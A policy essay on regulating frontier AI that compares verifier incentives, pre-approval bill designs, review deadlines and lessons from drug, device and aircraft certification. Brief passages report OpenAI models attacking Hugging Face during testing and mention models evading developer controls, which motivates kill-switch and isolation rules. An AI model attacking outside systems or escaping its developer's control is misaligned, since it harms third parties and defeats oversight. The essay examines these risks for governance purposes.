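Suppose the contract is worth $50 million, the licence is worth $150 million, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points. Leniency then saves the verifier $20 million on average, so it pays unless the chance of discovery is above about 13%. If officials would learn of a bad assessment only through a disaster, and the chance of a disaster is 1%, leniency costs the verifier only $1.5 million on average.

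Even if every verifier were honest, a developer could still look for one that would approve its safeguards. If five verifiers each had an independent 50% chance of finding the safeguards inadequate, the chance that all five would do so would be only about 3%. A developer that knew their views could therefore nearly always find one that would approve. Real verifiers would share some opinions, which would make this harder, but under deep uncertainty they could still honestly disagree about a lot.

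Bond ratings offer a fairly clean test of whether it matters who pays the rater. Moody's started charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P made the same change, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

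Verifiers who are paid only when they find faults may lose the incentive to look for them. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han warned of this problem in *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a market of private regulators. Companies adjust to how closely they are watched, so a vigilant regulator soon catches too little unsafe behaviour to earn back the cost of its work. They recommend paying regulators by default, except when they miss something they should have found.

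The July text has a similar exception. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified fell short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. But the bill also protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would risk verifying a model that might do $1 trillion of harm without some protection, but the bill gives so much that a merely careless verifier would risk little more than losing its licence.

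### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups.

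Plants in one group carried on as before. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of about 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

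Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Average pollution from plants in the reformed group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. This matters more than the improvement in reporting, because the purpose of an audit is to change what companies do.

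Reviewers' independence can matter as much as their technical skill. The old auditors caught at most 7 of every 59 violators, about 12%. If safety reviewers caught as small a share of dangerous models, the 30-day review in the earlier illustration would be worthwhile only when the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds about 13%, compared with 2.7% if they caught 60%.

The trial has two limits as a guide to AI. First, the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the results do not show how much random assignment or pooled pay would achieve alone. Second, an engineer can check a smokestack reading by taking another one. This is similar to a compliance audit, where a second auditor can look at the same dates and test logs, but much less like a judgement of adequacy, where a second verifier may disagree simply because it views the risk differently.

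### What the current proposals leave out

| | Reformed audits in Gujarat | FRONTIER Act, July text | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | A random draw | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The developer | The developer |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | Independent engineers, on a random sample | The Under Secretary, who may order a repeat assessment | Nobody announced |

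The FRONTIER Act bars a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to disclose their funding. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether IVOs are independent. But the ban on paying for a particular result doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor next time.

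Random assignment would solve that problem, because a verifier would no longer lose its next contract by writing a harsh report, so r in the formula would fall to zero. It would also stop developers from shopping among honest verifiers for the most optimistic one. But there are only a handful of very large developers, and a verifier may need months to understand one company's systems. Assignments lasting two or three years would preserve some of that knowledge. Developers would reasonably worry about a firm that examines their secrets and then moves to a rival, so the confidentiality rules would have to be strict.

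Paying verifiers from a pooled fund should be easier. The July text already requires large developers to pay fees that cover the cost of a federal register, and Congress could add a levy for verification. The cost would be small compared with the $10 billion a company must have spent on AI development to fall into the top tier.

Repeat checks also need only a small change, which is to choose some of them at random. The Under Secretary could already order a fresh assessment to validate an earlier one, but only when officials judged it necessary. Random checks would be harder for a verifier to anticipate. With the figures above, if a repeat check always exposed leniency, a 20% chance of one would cost a lenient verifier $30 million on average, more than the $20 million it stood to gain.

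None of this would help much if a bad report had no consequences. Gujarat's plants had reason to clean up because the regulator who received the audits could close them. Under the July text, an IVO's finding that safeguards are inadequate leads mainly to correspondence and publicity unless catastrophe is imminent. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would give verifiers' findings more force by using them to decide whether a developer gets a licence.

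## How pre-approval would work

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it "a full-on licensing regime" because no developer could release an advanced model until the government approved it. Nineteen months earlier, Senator Schatz had told Altman that he did not think anybody on his side was proposing pre-approval.

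How heavily pre-approval burdens developers depends largely on details such as how much proof of safety is enough and what happens when officials run late. If a developer automatically receives a licence when officials don't respond within 30 days, the requirement changes little. If the developer must prove that its model is safe and officials have no deadline, the same requirement could keep every new model off the market.

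### Four designs

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act the day before Schiff introduced his bill, according to Targeted News Service. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, described the aim more modestly in a statement from Jacobs's office, saying companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

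Two companies had proposed alternatives in June. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework offers lawmakers several ways to block or deter dangerous releases without requiring approval for each one. OpenAI's blueprint for democratic governance would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory but leave the release decision with the developer. Fatima Faisal Khan, who examined OpenAI's plan clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advisory.

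| Proposal | Who tests the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Withhold the approval that a developer needs for release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Set safety standards and block a model |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, then an independent evaluator | Seek fines, a ban on new releases or limits on existing models, after a listed violation |
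| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Recommend safeguards |

### What triggers a review

A law could require approval before training, before internal use or before public release. If approval came before training, officials would have no model to test and could judge only the developer's plans, security and record. If it came just before release, they could test a finished model, but the developer's staff might have been using it for months. MONITOR's approval and OpenAI's evaluation both come before release. The SAFE draft's requirement applies earlier, before internal use.

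Developers also keep changing models after release, and a full review of every small update would be wasteful. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Anthropic would require a new public report on a model's abilities and safeguards, which it calls a system card, when the model is materially more capable than any the developer has already deployed, or when it is comparable but has materially weaker safeguards.

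Whether an update needs a new review can depend on which earlier version it is compared with. Suppose the law requires a new review when a model scores more than 10% higher than the previous release on an agreed test. A developer could then release nine updates, each scoring 8% higher than the last, and double the score without a new review. Comparing each update with the last version that officials reviewed would prevent this, because the second update would already score about 17% higher.

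### What the developer hands over

Under Anthropic's framework, the agency would work mainly from documents. The developer would publish system cards and a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted versions, have access to the most capable models and publish a review saying whether it disagrees with the developer's main claims. It would also say whether the developer had cut anything important from the public version.

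Anthropic suggests rating evaluators, assigning the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases, and paying them from a common fund. The ratings and random assignment would address the problem of developers choosing lenient evaluators. But these are suggestions, and the compulsory part begins only six months after the law passes. A model released soon after one risk report might also be in use for months before an evaluator reviews the next.

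Evaluators inside a company, as in the SAFE draft, would depend less on what the developer chose to submit. They could see failed tests as well as successful ones, and start work before the model was finished. In September, Schiff called "truly independent monitors" within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). But evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their view of the risks, so an agency would probably need to rotate them.

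### How much proof is enough

An official who wants to minimise expected losses should refuse a model when the harm it may do outweighs the cost of refusing a safe one. Using the earlier symbols, this means refusing when

p·H > (1 − p)·L

If a dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm and a wrongful refusal would cost $2 billion, officials should refuse any model with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If the harm would be $1 trillion, the limit falls to about 0.2%. The ordinary civil court standard of "more likely than not" would be far more permissive, since officials would refuse a model only if its chance of being dangerous were above 50%.

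The amount of proof required for pre-approval can matter more than who bears the burden of proof, which is where supporters and opponents often focus. Suppose, for example, that everyone agrees the evidence leaves a 10% chance that a model is dangerous.

| What the law requires | Result |
|---|---|
| The developer must show that the model is probably safe | Release |
| The developer must show with 99% confidence that the model is safe | No release |
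| The agency must show that the model is probably dangerous | Release |
| The agency must show at least a 5% chance of danger | No release |

A government power to block a release can be stricter than a licensing requirement if the regulator needs little proof of danger to block and the developer needs little proof of safety to get a licence. The burden of proof matters most when there is hardly any evidence, because whoever bears it then loses. Since the developer has the model and most of the test results, putting the burden on the developer also gives it a reason to produce more evidence.

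A change in wording can greatly affect when the government could intervene, as Anthropic's proposals show. In the June framework, an agency could act when a risk assessment or independent evaluation finds "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", even after taking safeguards into account. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

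If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the risk would surely be significant. But officials might struggle to show that it was imminent if nobody knew of anyone planning to try. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, which is hard to accept for this part of it. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

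### Deadlines and silence

Frontier developers replace their models every few months, so a slow approval could last as long as the model's commercial life. An agency can be slow even when it seems to have enough staff. Suppose that five developers each submit four models a year, at unpredictable times, and that reviews vary in length. If the agency receives λ applications a year, can complete μ reviews and takes them one at a time, a standard queueing model gives the average time from application to decision, in years, as

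1 / (μ − λ)

The share of reviews that miss a deadline of T years is e^(−(μ − λ)T). The results below assume 20 applications a year and a 60-day deadline.

| Reviews the agency can complete in a year | Average time to a decision | Share that miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 91 days | 52% |
| 32 | 30 days | 14% |
| 44 | 15 days | 2% |

If an agency receives an average of 20 applications a year and can complete 24 reviews, it would still miss more than half of its deadlines, because applications sometimes arrive close together and the backlog takes months to clear. Increasing its capacity by a third, to 32 reviews a year, would cut the average time from application to decision by two-thirds.

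If the law treats a missed deadline as a refusal, a staff shortage causes wrongful delay, whereas if the law treats it as permission, the same shortage lets models out before officials have finished testing them. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer may release its model without penalty if CAISI misses the deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware. Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when CAISI was busiest. OpenAI has a fair reason for its choice, since officials who face no deadline can block a model indefinitely without having to give a reason or defend it in court.

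Khan suggests giving the evaluator a limited extension instead of automatically allowing the model's release. In the example, 30 more days would reduce the share of missed deadlines from 14% to 5% for the agency that can complete 32 reviews, but only from 52% to 37% for the one that can complete 24. An extension therefore would not make up for a shortage of staff.

Legislators could also set different defaults for different levels of danger. If officials missed the deadline, most models could be approved automatically, but a model that had crossed a threshold for biological weapons could be refused, because a wrongful release might be impossible to reverse. Under either default, the deadline should be paused while officials wait for the developer to answer questions, so that a developer can't win approval by answering slowly.

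### Appeal and withdrawal

When an agency refuses a licence, the developer has to challenge the refusal while its model stays off the market. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the agency would instead have to ask a court to impose a penalty or ban while the model stayed on the market. If a case took nine months and developers replaced their models every six, whoever had to wait for the judgment would in practice have lost. Anthropic therefore suggests fast-tracked cases or, for imminent catastrophic risks, provisional orders that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

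Another of its options would restrict the agency to four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, despite the safeguards in use.

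The agency could not act on its own view of the risk. This would protect developers from officials who exaggerate a danger or want to punish a company for political reasons, and Anthropic would add a rule that equally capable models must meet the same standards. But if a qualified evaluator with full access wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency would have no grounds to act under this version of the framework, even if government scientists knew from secret intelligence that the model was unsafe. The decision would in effect be made by an evaluator that nobody elected or appointed to make it.

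An agency that approves models also needs to be able to withdraw approval when it learns something new. Under Anthropic's framework, it could learn late. The framework gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and it copies California's definition of such an incident, including the gap that the attack on Hugging Face exposed a month later.

Withdrawal also requires that the developer be technically able to carry out the order. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Requiring this ability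 would be useful alongside any of the four designs, including OpenAI's.

### Does approval suit this product?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote *An FDA for AI?* (2024) with Carson Ezell. They define approval regulation as a system that combines minimum standards for experiments with a government licence that depends, at least partly, on the results. A licence that a company can get just by filling in forms is not approval regulation, because it requires no experiment. They conclude that a simple copy of the FDA's system would fit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

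Defining the product to be approved is difficult. A pill contains the same drug a year after approval, but a model can gain new abilities when someone connects it to other software or trains it further. Officials could respond by approving a model together with its safeguards and permitted uses. The approval would then better reflect how the model is used, but officials would have more changes to review.

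Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. A drug trial measures outcomes that researchers choose in advance, but nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model might do. This uncertainty and the weakness of the tests are as much a problem for a developer deciding alone as for an official.

Their third concern is that harm can spread. A bad drug mainly injures the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, but a model can help one user harm millions of people who never used it. This strengthens the case for some kind of public control, because the user's consent does not protect anyone else.

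Several companies often share responsibility for an AI system, and a licence for the company that trains the model would not control the companies that adapt or run it. Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem, since doctors sometimes prescribe approved drugs for unapproved purposes.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests first. This is a good argument for building the evidence and staff that an approval system would need, but it leaves open what to do about a dangerous model that arrives before these are in place.

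### Whether officials could keep up

CAISI has a budget of about $15 million. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, including equipment, that would pay for 30 people. With 20 applications a year, the agency could spend one and a half person-years on each model if it did nothing else. Khan estimates that the House draft bill of June implied a budget of roughly $100 million. On the same assumptions, that would pay for 200 people, or ten person-years per model.

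The extra $85 million is small compared with the cost of delay. At the earlier illustrative figure of $50 million a day, it would pay for itself if it shortened one model's review by two days. Introducing pre-approval without this funding would cost far more than it saved.

Money would not solve the problem immediately. Khan argues that computing power for tests is comparatively cheap, and that the real constraints are scarce experts and secure computers for classified work. Most people who know how to evaluate a frontier model work for the companies that CAISI would have to judge. Flexible hiring rules would let the agency recruit them faster but would not enable it to match their salaries. Staff who expect to return to industry may also hesitate to offend a future employer, so Khan recommends conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods between government and industry jobs.

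She also questions whether the government needs private assessors. They are useful when an agency has thousands of products to check, but there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government testing might be quicker to set up and more independent, though there would be more to test if the law covered every new version and internal model.

Starting the review before the model is finished could save more time. Suppose a review takes 60 days of work and evaluators inside the company can do 45 of them during development. The review would then delay release by 15 days instead of 60, saving society $2.25 billion on the same figures. Some of the early work would be wasted if later training changed the model's abilities, so evaluators would have to repeat the most important tests in the final 15 days.

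The proposals differ on what should happen while the agency is still growing. OpenAI would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory only once it had enough expertise and capacity. But OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, and Khan warns that doing this too early would remove the state rules before the federal system worked. The SAFE draft would leave stronger state laws in place. It would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills but see this delay as its biggest problem.

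### The cost to smaller companies

A $20 million application would take 4% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but only 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. The delay can do more harm than the cost. A start-up with enough cash for six months might not survive a six-month review, while a large company can sell its older models in the meantime.

Thresholds reduce this burden by exempting small companies. But Khan compares OpenAI's audit and evaluation requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it is about to join the leaders. How much these requirements protect established companies depends on where the threshold is and who pays, and OpenAI's blueprint specifies neither. Raising the threshold would help new competitors but would also exempt more potentially dangerous models. It may be better to charge fees in proportion to revenue and review every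 sufficiently capable model.

Large companies could also gain an advantage by helping to write the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures of AI self-improvement with frontier developers and to use data they supply. Khan thinks this could give the industry more lasting influence than the wording of the law. A test designed around one company's safeguards might fail a competitor whose different method works just as well. CAISI will need the companies' expertise, but it could publish its methods, ask outsiders to check them and make the final decision on what the tests include.

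### Inside the laboratory

If a law requires approval only for public release, a developer can keep using an unapproved model for its own research. The SAFE draft addresses this gap most directly. Besides testing models before internal use, CAISI could require companies to maintain human oversight and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

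Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce but could miss much of the growth in capabilities. Suppose CAISI allowed a company to double its training computation each year. If better methods also cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the company's effective computation would grow sixfold annually. Limits on capabilities would address the danger directly, but developers and officials would first have to agree on how to measure them. A developer might also find out only after training a model that it had exceeded the limit.

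Reviewing models before internal use also makes delays add up. If a 30-day review applies only to release, the public receives each model a month late, but the developer can use it to build the next one in the meantime. If the developer has to wait before using it internally, a company that would otherwise produce a new generation every six months would produce one every seven. After three and a half years, it would have completed six generations instead of seven. People who think AI-driven research is moving too fast would see this as an advantage.

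Even a review before internal use might come too late. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, and any evaluator, public or private, has to test a model before approving it. Developers would therefore also need rules on isolating models during tests, and somebody would have to check that the isolation worked.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act takes a lighter approach: it would direct CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The office says the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Tracking could supply the measurements that limits like those in the SAFE draft would need, but it would not stop a dangerous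 project.

### Open and foreign models

Pre-approval has its clearest advantage with open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. Khan points out that OpenAI's plan for reporting incidents would not cover these models well, because it assumes the developer can see how people use its model. But a review before release helps only if the agency can regulate the developer.

An American agency could stop an American company from publishing a model. It could also forbid American cloud companies to host an unapproved foreign model, which would discourage ordinary businesses from using it. But the agency could not stop a criminal from downloading the weights from a server abroad. Suppose a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model six months after the agency refuses a domestic one. The refusal has then provided six months of protection, minus the benefits the domestic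 model would have brought.

Those six months could help defend against cyberattacks, especially if the agency let selected defenders use the refused model to find and fix flaws. They would be less useful against biological weapons. Anthropic's framework warns that defences such as disease surveillance and medical stockpiles take years to build. Refusing a model would help more if the government had already started building these defences, or if other countries also refused similar models.

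Pre-approval is harder for smaller countries because most frontier models are foreign. In December 2026 the UK government refused to make testing compulsory, saying that Britain could lose access to foreign models as a result. The concern is reasonable but easy to overstate. Suppose a model earns its developer $10 billion a year, including $300 million from one country. If testing for that country costs $50 million, the developer would still gain by complying. It would be more likely to release the model there a few months late than to abandon the market. A threat to leave is more credible if the tests might expose trade secrets, or if other governments would copy them.

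A country in this position could accept test results from a government it trusts, which would spare developers a second review. But this works only if the other government requires tests, and no US statute requires them. Britain's AI Security Institute already evaluates models from American companies that have agreed to cooperate. That arrangement preserves access, but a company could stop cooperating just when the institute most needed to see a model.

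## What approval has done in medicine, aviation and Chinese AI

Governments have required official approval for drugs, medical devices and aircraft for decades, and China has required something similar for public AI chatbots since 2023. The effects of approval are best documented for drugs, where researchers have tried to measure the harm from both approving too readily and waiting too long.

### How a drug earns approval

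The FDA judges a new drug mainly on trials that its maker runs and pays for. After tests in animals, the maker usually takes the drug through three phases of human trials:

- In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose.
- In phase 2, they give it to as many as a few hundred patients, to see whether it seems to work and what side effects appear.
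- In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, whom they usually assign at random.

The number of people at risk therefore increases only as evidence accumulates. According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, the FDA has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials before approval.

The best-known success of drug approval was keeping thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, off the US market. When a company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, a drug could go on sale automatically unless the FDA objected within 60 days. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was too weak. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time, until doctors in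 Germany and Australia linked the drug to birth defects in late 1961. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required makers to prove that their drugs worked.

When Kelsey first objected to thalidomide, she did not know about the birth defects, so she could not have shown that the drug was dangerous. She could keep it off the market only because the company had to supply convincing evidence that it was safe, which makes the case a strong example of why the burden of proof matters under deep uncertainty. But the delay was useful because patients in other countries were already taking the drug, and their children's injuries revealed the danger. An American official who held back an AI model might also learn from its release abroad, but a pathogen made with the model's help could reach the United States too.

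Approval does not catch every safety problem. A side effect that none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers could still affect one patient in 1,000. The same arithmetic limits tests of AI safeguards. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Nicholas Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later needed a serious new warning or other safety action, but only three were withdrawn because of safety problems. In Canada, companies or officials withdrew 4.2% of the drugs approved between 1990 and 2009, according to *How safe are new drugs?*. Most of these problems were manageable because doctors could change how they used a drug, or stop prescribing it, after seeing the first injuries.

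### Counting the cost of delay and of haste

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines. Its average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster access to drugs from this change was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated the harm from drugs that companies had submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Under worst-case assumptions, the loss was at most 56,000 years of life, so even the lowest estimate of the benefit was two and a half times the highest estimate of the harm. However, the benefit is a sum of money converted into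 years of life rather than a count of patients who survived.

Deadlines may also have made some decisions worse. Daniel Carpenter, who doubts that a copy of the FDA would suit AI, worked with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn to study drug approvals. They found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. They originally estimated that the odds of a safety withdrawal were about five times as high, with a plausible range from slightly higher to nearly 28 times as high. The FDA disputed their data. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that many approvals came just before the deadline, which might have unintended consequences for safety.

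Downing and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference. Safety problems were about 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to a deadline, but less than half as frequent among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days. Reviewers probably finish quickly when a drug is straightforward, so this does not prove that fast reviews are safe. But it suggests that the danger comes from forcing a decision on a hard case rather than from speed itself.

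Funding for reviewers can cut delay substantially, which is encouraging for AI. The deadline studies also support letting officials extend the review of a difficult model. But the favourable balance of benefit over harm that Philipson and colleagues found may not apply to AI. A drug's harm is mostly confined to its users, so 56,000 years of life was a believable upper limit on the loss. Nobody can set a comparable limit on the harm from a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

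The FDA can also grant "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious illnesses on the basis of a surrogate, an early sign that a drug may help, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* notes that cancer drugs account for more than 80% of these approvals and that the FDA requires further studies afterwards to confirm the benefit.

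Drugs that take expedited routes to approval are 3.5 times as likely to receive the FDA's most serious warning later, according to research that *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites. In Europe, a study of approvals from 1999 to 2009, described in *The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints*, found no increase in safety alerts or withdrawals after expedited review. But the paper also reports that most new cancer drugs approved on surrogate endpoints seem to have brought little or no improvement in survival or quality of life.

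Nearly all the evidence about dangerous AI capabilities comes from surrogate measures. Testers use a model's virology score to estimate its ability to help with an attack, much as drug researchers use tumour shrinkage to estimate whether a drug prolongs life. Drug researchers can eventually check their surrogates against patient outcomes, and still often find them misleading. AI testers have hardly any outcomes to check against, apart from a few studies such as the Massachusetts laboratory trial.

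### Why officials fear one error more

If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, journalists can name the victims and Congress can ask who signed the approval. Most people who die because the agency held back a drug never learn that it might have helped. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could not find a single congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

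This can make a careful official much stricter than society would want. In the earlier example of a model that might do $100 billion of harm, officials should accept up to about a 2% chance of danger. An official who expects full blame for a disaster, but only a tenth of the blame deserved for a wrongful refusal, would accept about 0.2%.

The FDA's standards seem too strict for the most desperate patients. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one for different diseases. The usual standard allows about a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. They calculated that the best figure for advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it, would be above 20%. For some less deadly conditions, they found the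 usual standard too lenient.

Political pressure can correct part of the imbalance when the victims of delay become visible. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency created quicker routes to them.

It is harder to predict whether an AI regulator would tend to approve or refuse models. The victims of a delayed model would be as hard to identify as those of a delayed drug. But a frontier developer would know exactly how much a delay cost it, and both the developer and its largest customers could afford to complain loudly. Defence officials might also want the model. After several years without a catastrophe, an agency could easily face more pressure to approve than to refuse.

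### Medical devices after lighter rules

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. The maker of a high-risk Class III device usually needs full approval based on clinical evidence, which costs an average of $75 million. The maker of a moderate-risk Class II device usually only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This costs about $24 million and delays sales by ten months. Makers of Class I devices generally just register their factories.

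The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class, which lets researchers see what happens when approval becomes easier. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares devices the agency moved with similar devices it left alone, using patents, FDA records, insurance claims and reports of injuries.

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Device types in the main analysis | 12 | 56 |
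| New patents | Up by at least 140% | Up by about 62%, but not significantly in the preferred comparison |
| Prices of procedures using the devices | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Reports of serious harm | No clear change, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down by 61–71% |

Moving device types from Class III to Class II had a large effect on competition. The companies with the least FDA experience submitted about 850% more new devices afterwards, compared with about 50% more from the most experienced. Some of these increases started from a low base. The number of companies entering the market for the first time rose by 600%, but from only one per device type every ten years.

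Surprisingly, injuries fell when the government stopped reviewing Class II devices. Rogers attributes this mainly to liability. In the 1990s, a company with FDA clearance could often use it as a defence in court. When its device moved to Class I, the company lost that defence and had more to fear from lawsuits by injured patients.

Two other results support this explanation. Safety improved more at large companies, which could pay damages, than at small ones, which could escape them through bankruptcy. When the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015, safety did not improve. The makers of those devices had already lost the legal protection, so the change did not expose them to new lawsuits.

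This is good evidence against giving AI developers immunity for passing an official review. A weak review combined with immunity may be worse than no review, because it replaces the threat of damages with a test that misses most of the danger. But the result does not show that liability could replace approval for catastrophic risks, because the devices injured individual patients whose doctors could often identify the cause, and the larger companies could pay damages.

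The FDA also chose devices that it had reason to think were fairly safe. It used past reports of harm to pick those that moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers therefore limits his findings to established, lower-risk devices and calls approval a compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking ones.

He then estimates that lighter rules stop making a type of device more dangerous once it has been in use for about 30 years, for a move from Class III to Class II, or about 63 years, for a move from Class II to Class I. Both figures are rough, especially the first, which rests on few device types. But general-purpose language models are less than a decade old, so people who cite the device study against pre-approval for AI would need to explain why frontier models resemble old devices more than new ones.

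### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises large manufacturers to appoint employees who examine airliner designs and approve much of the certification work on its behalf. The manufacturers pay these employees, although they are supposed to represent the FAA. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

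The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed less than five months later, killing all 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a reading from one sensor.

The main official inquiry is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the main factors, including production pressure, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation", meaning the divided loyalty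 of Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf.

The House committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. Boeing also kept the existence of MCAS from pilots, as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan.

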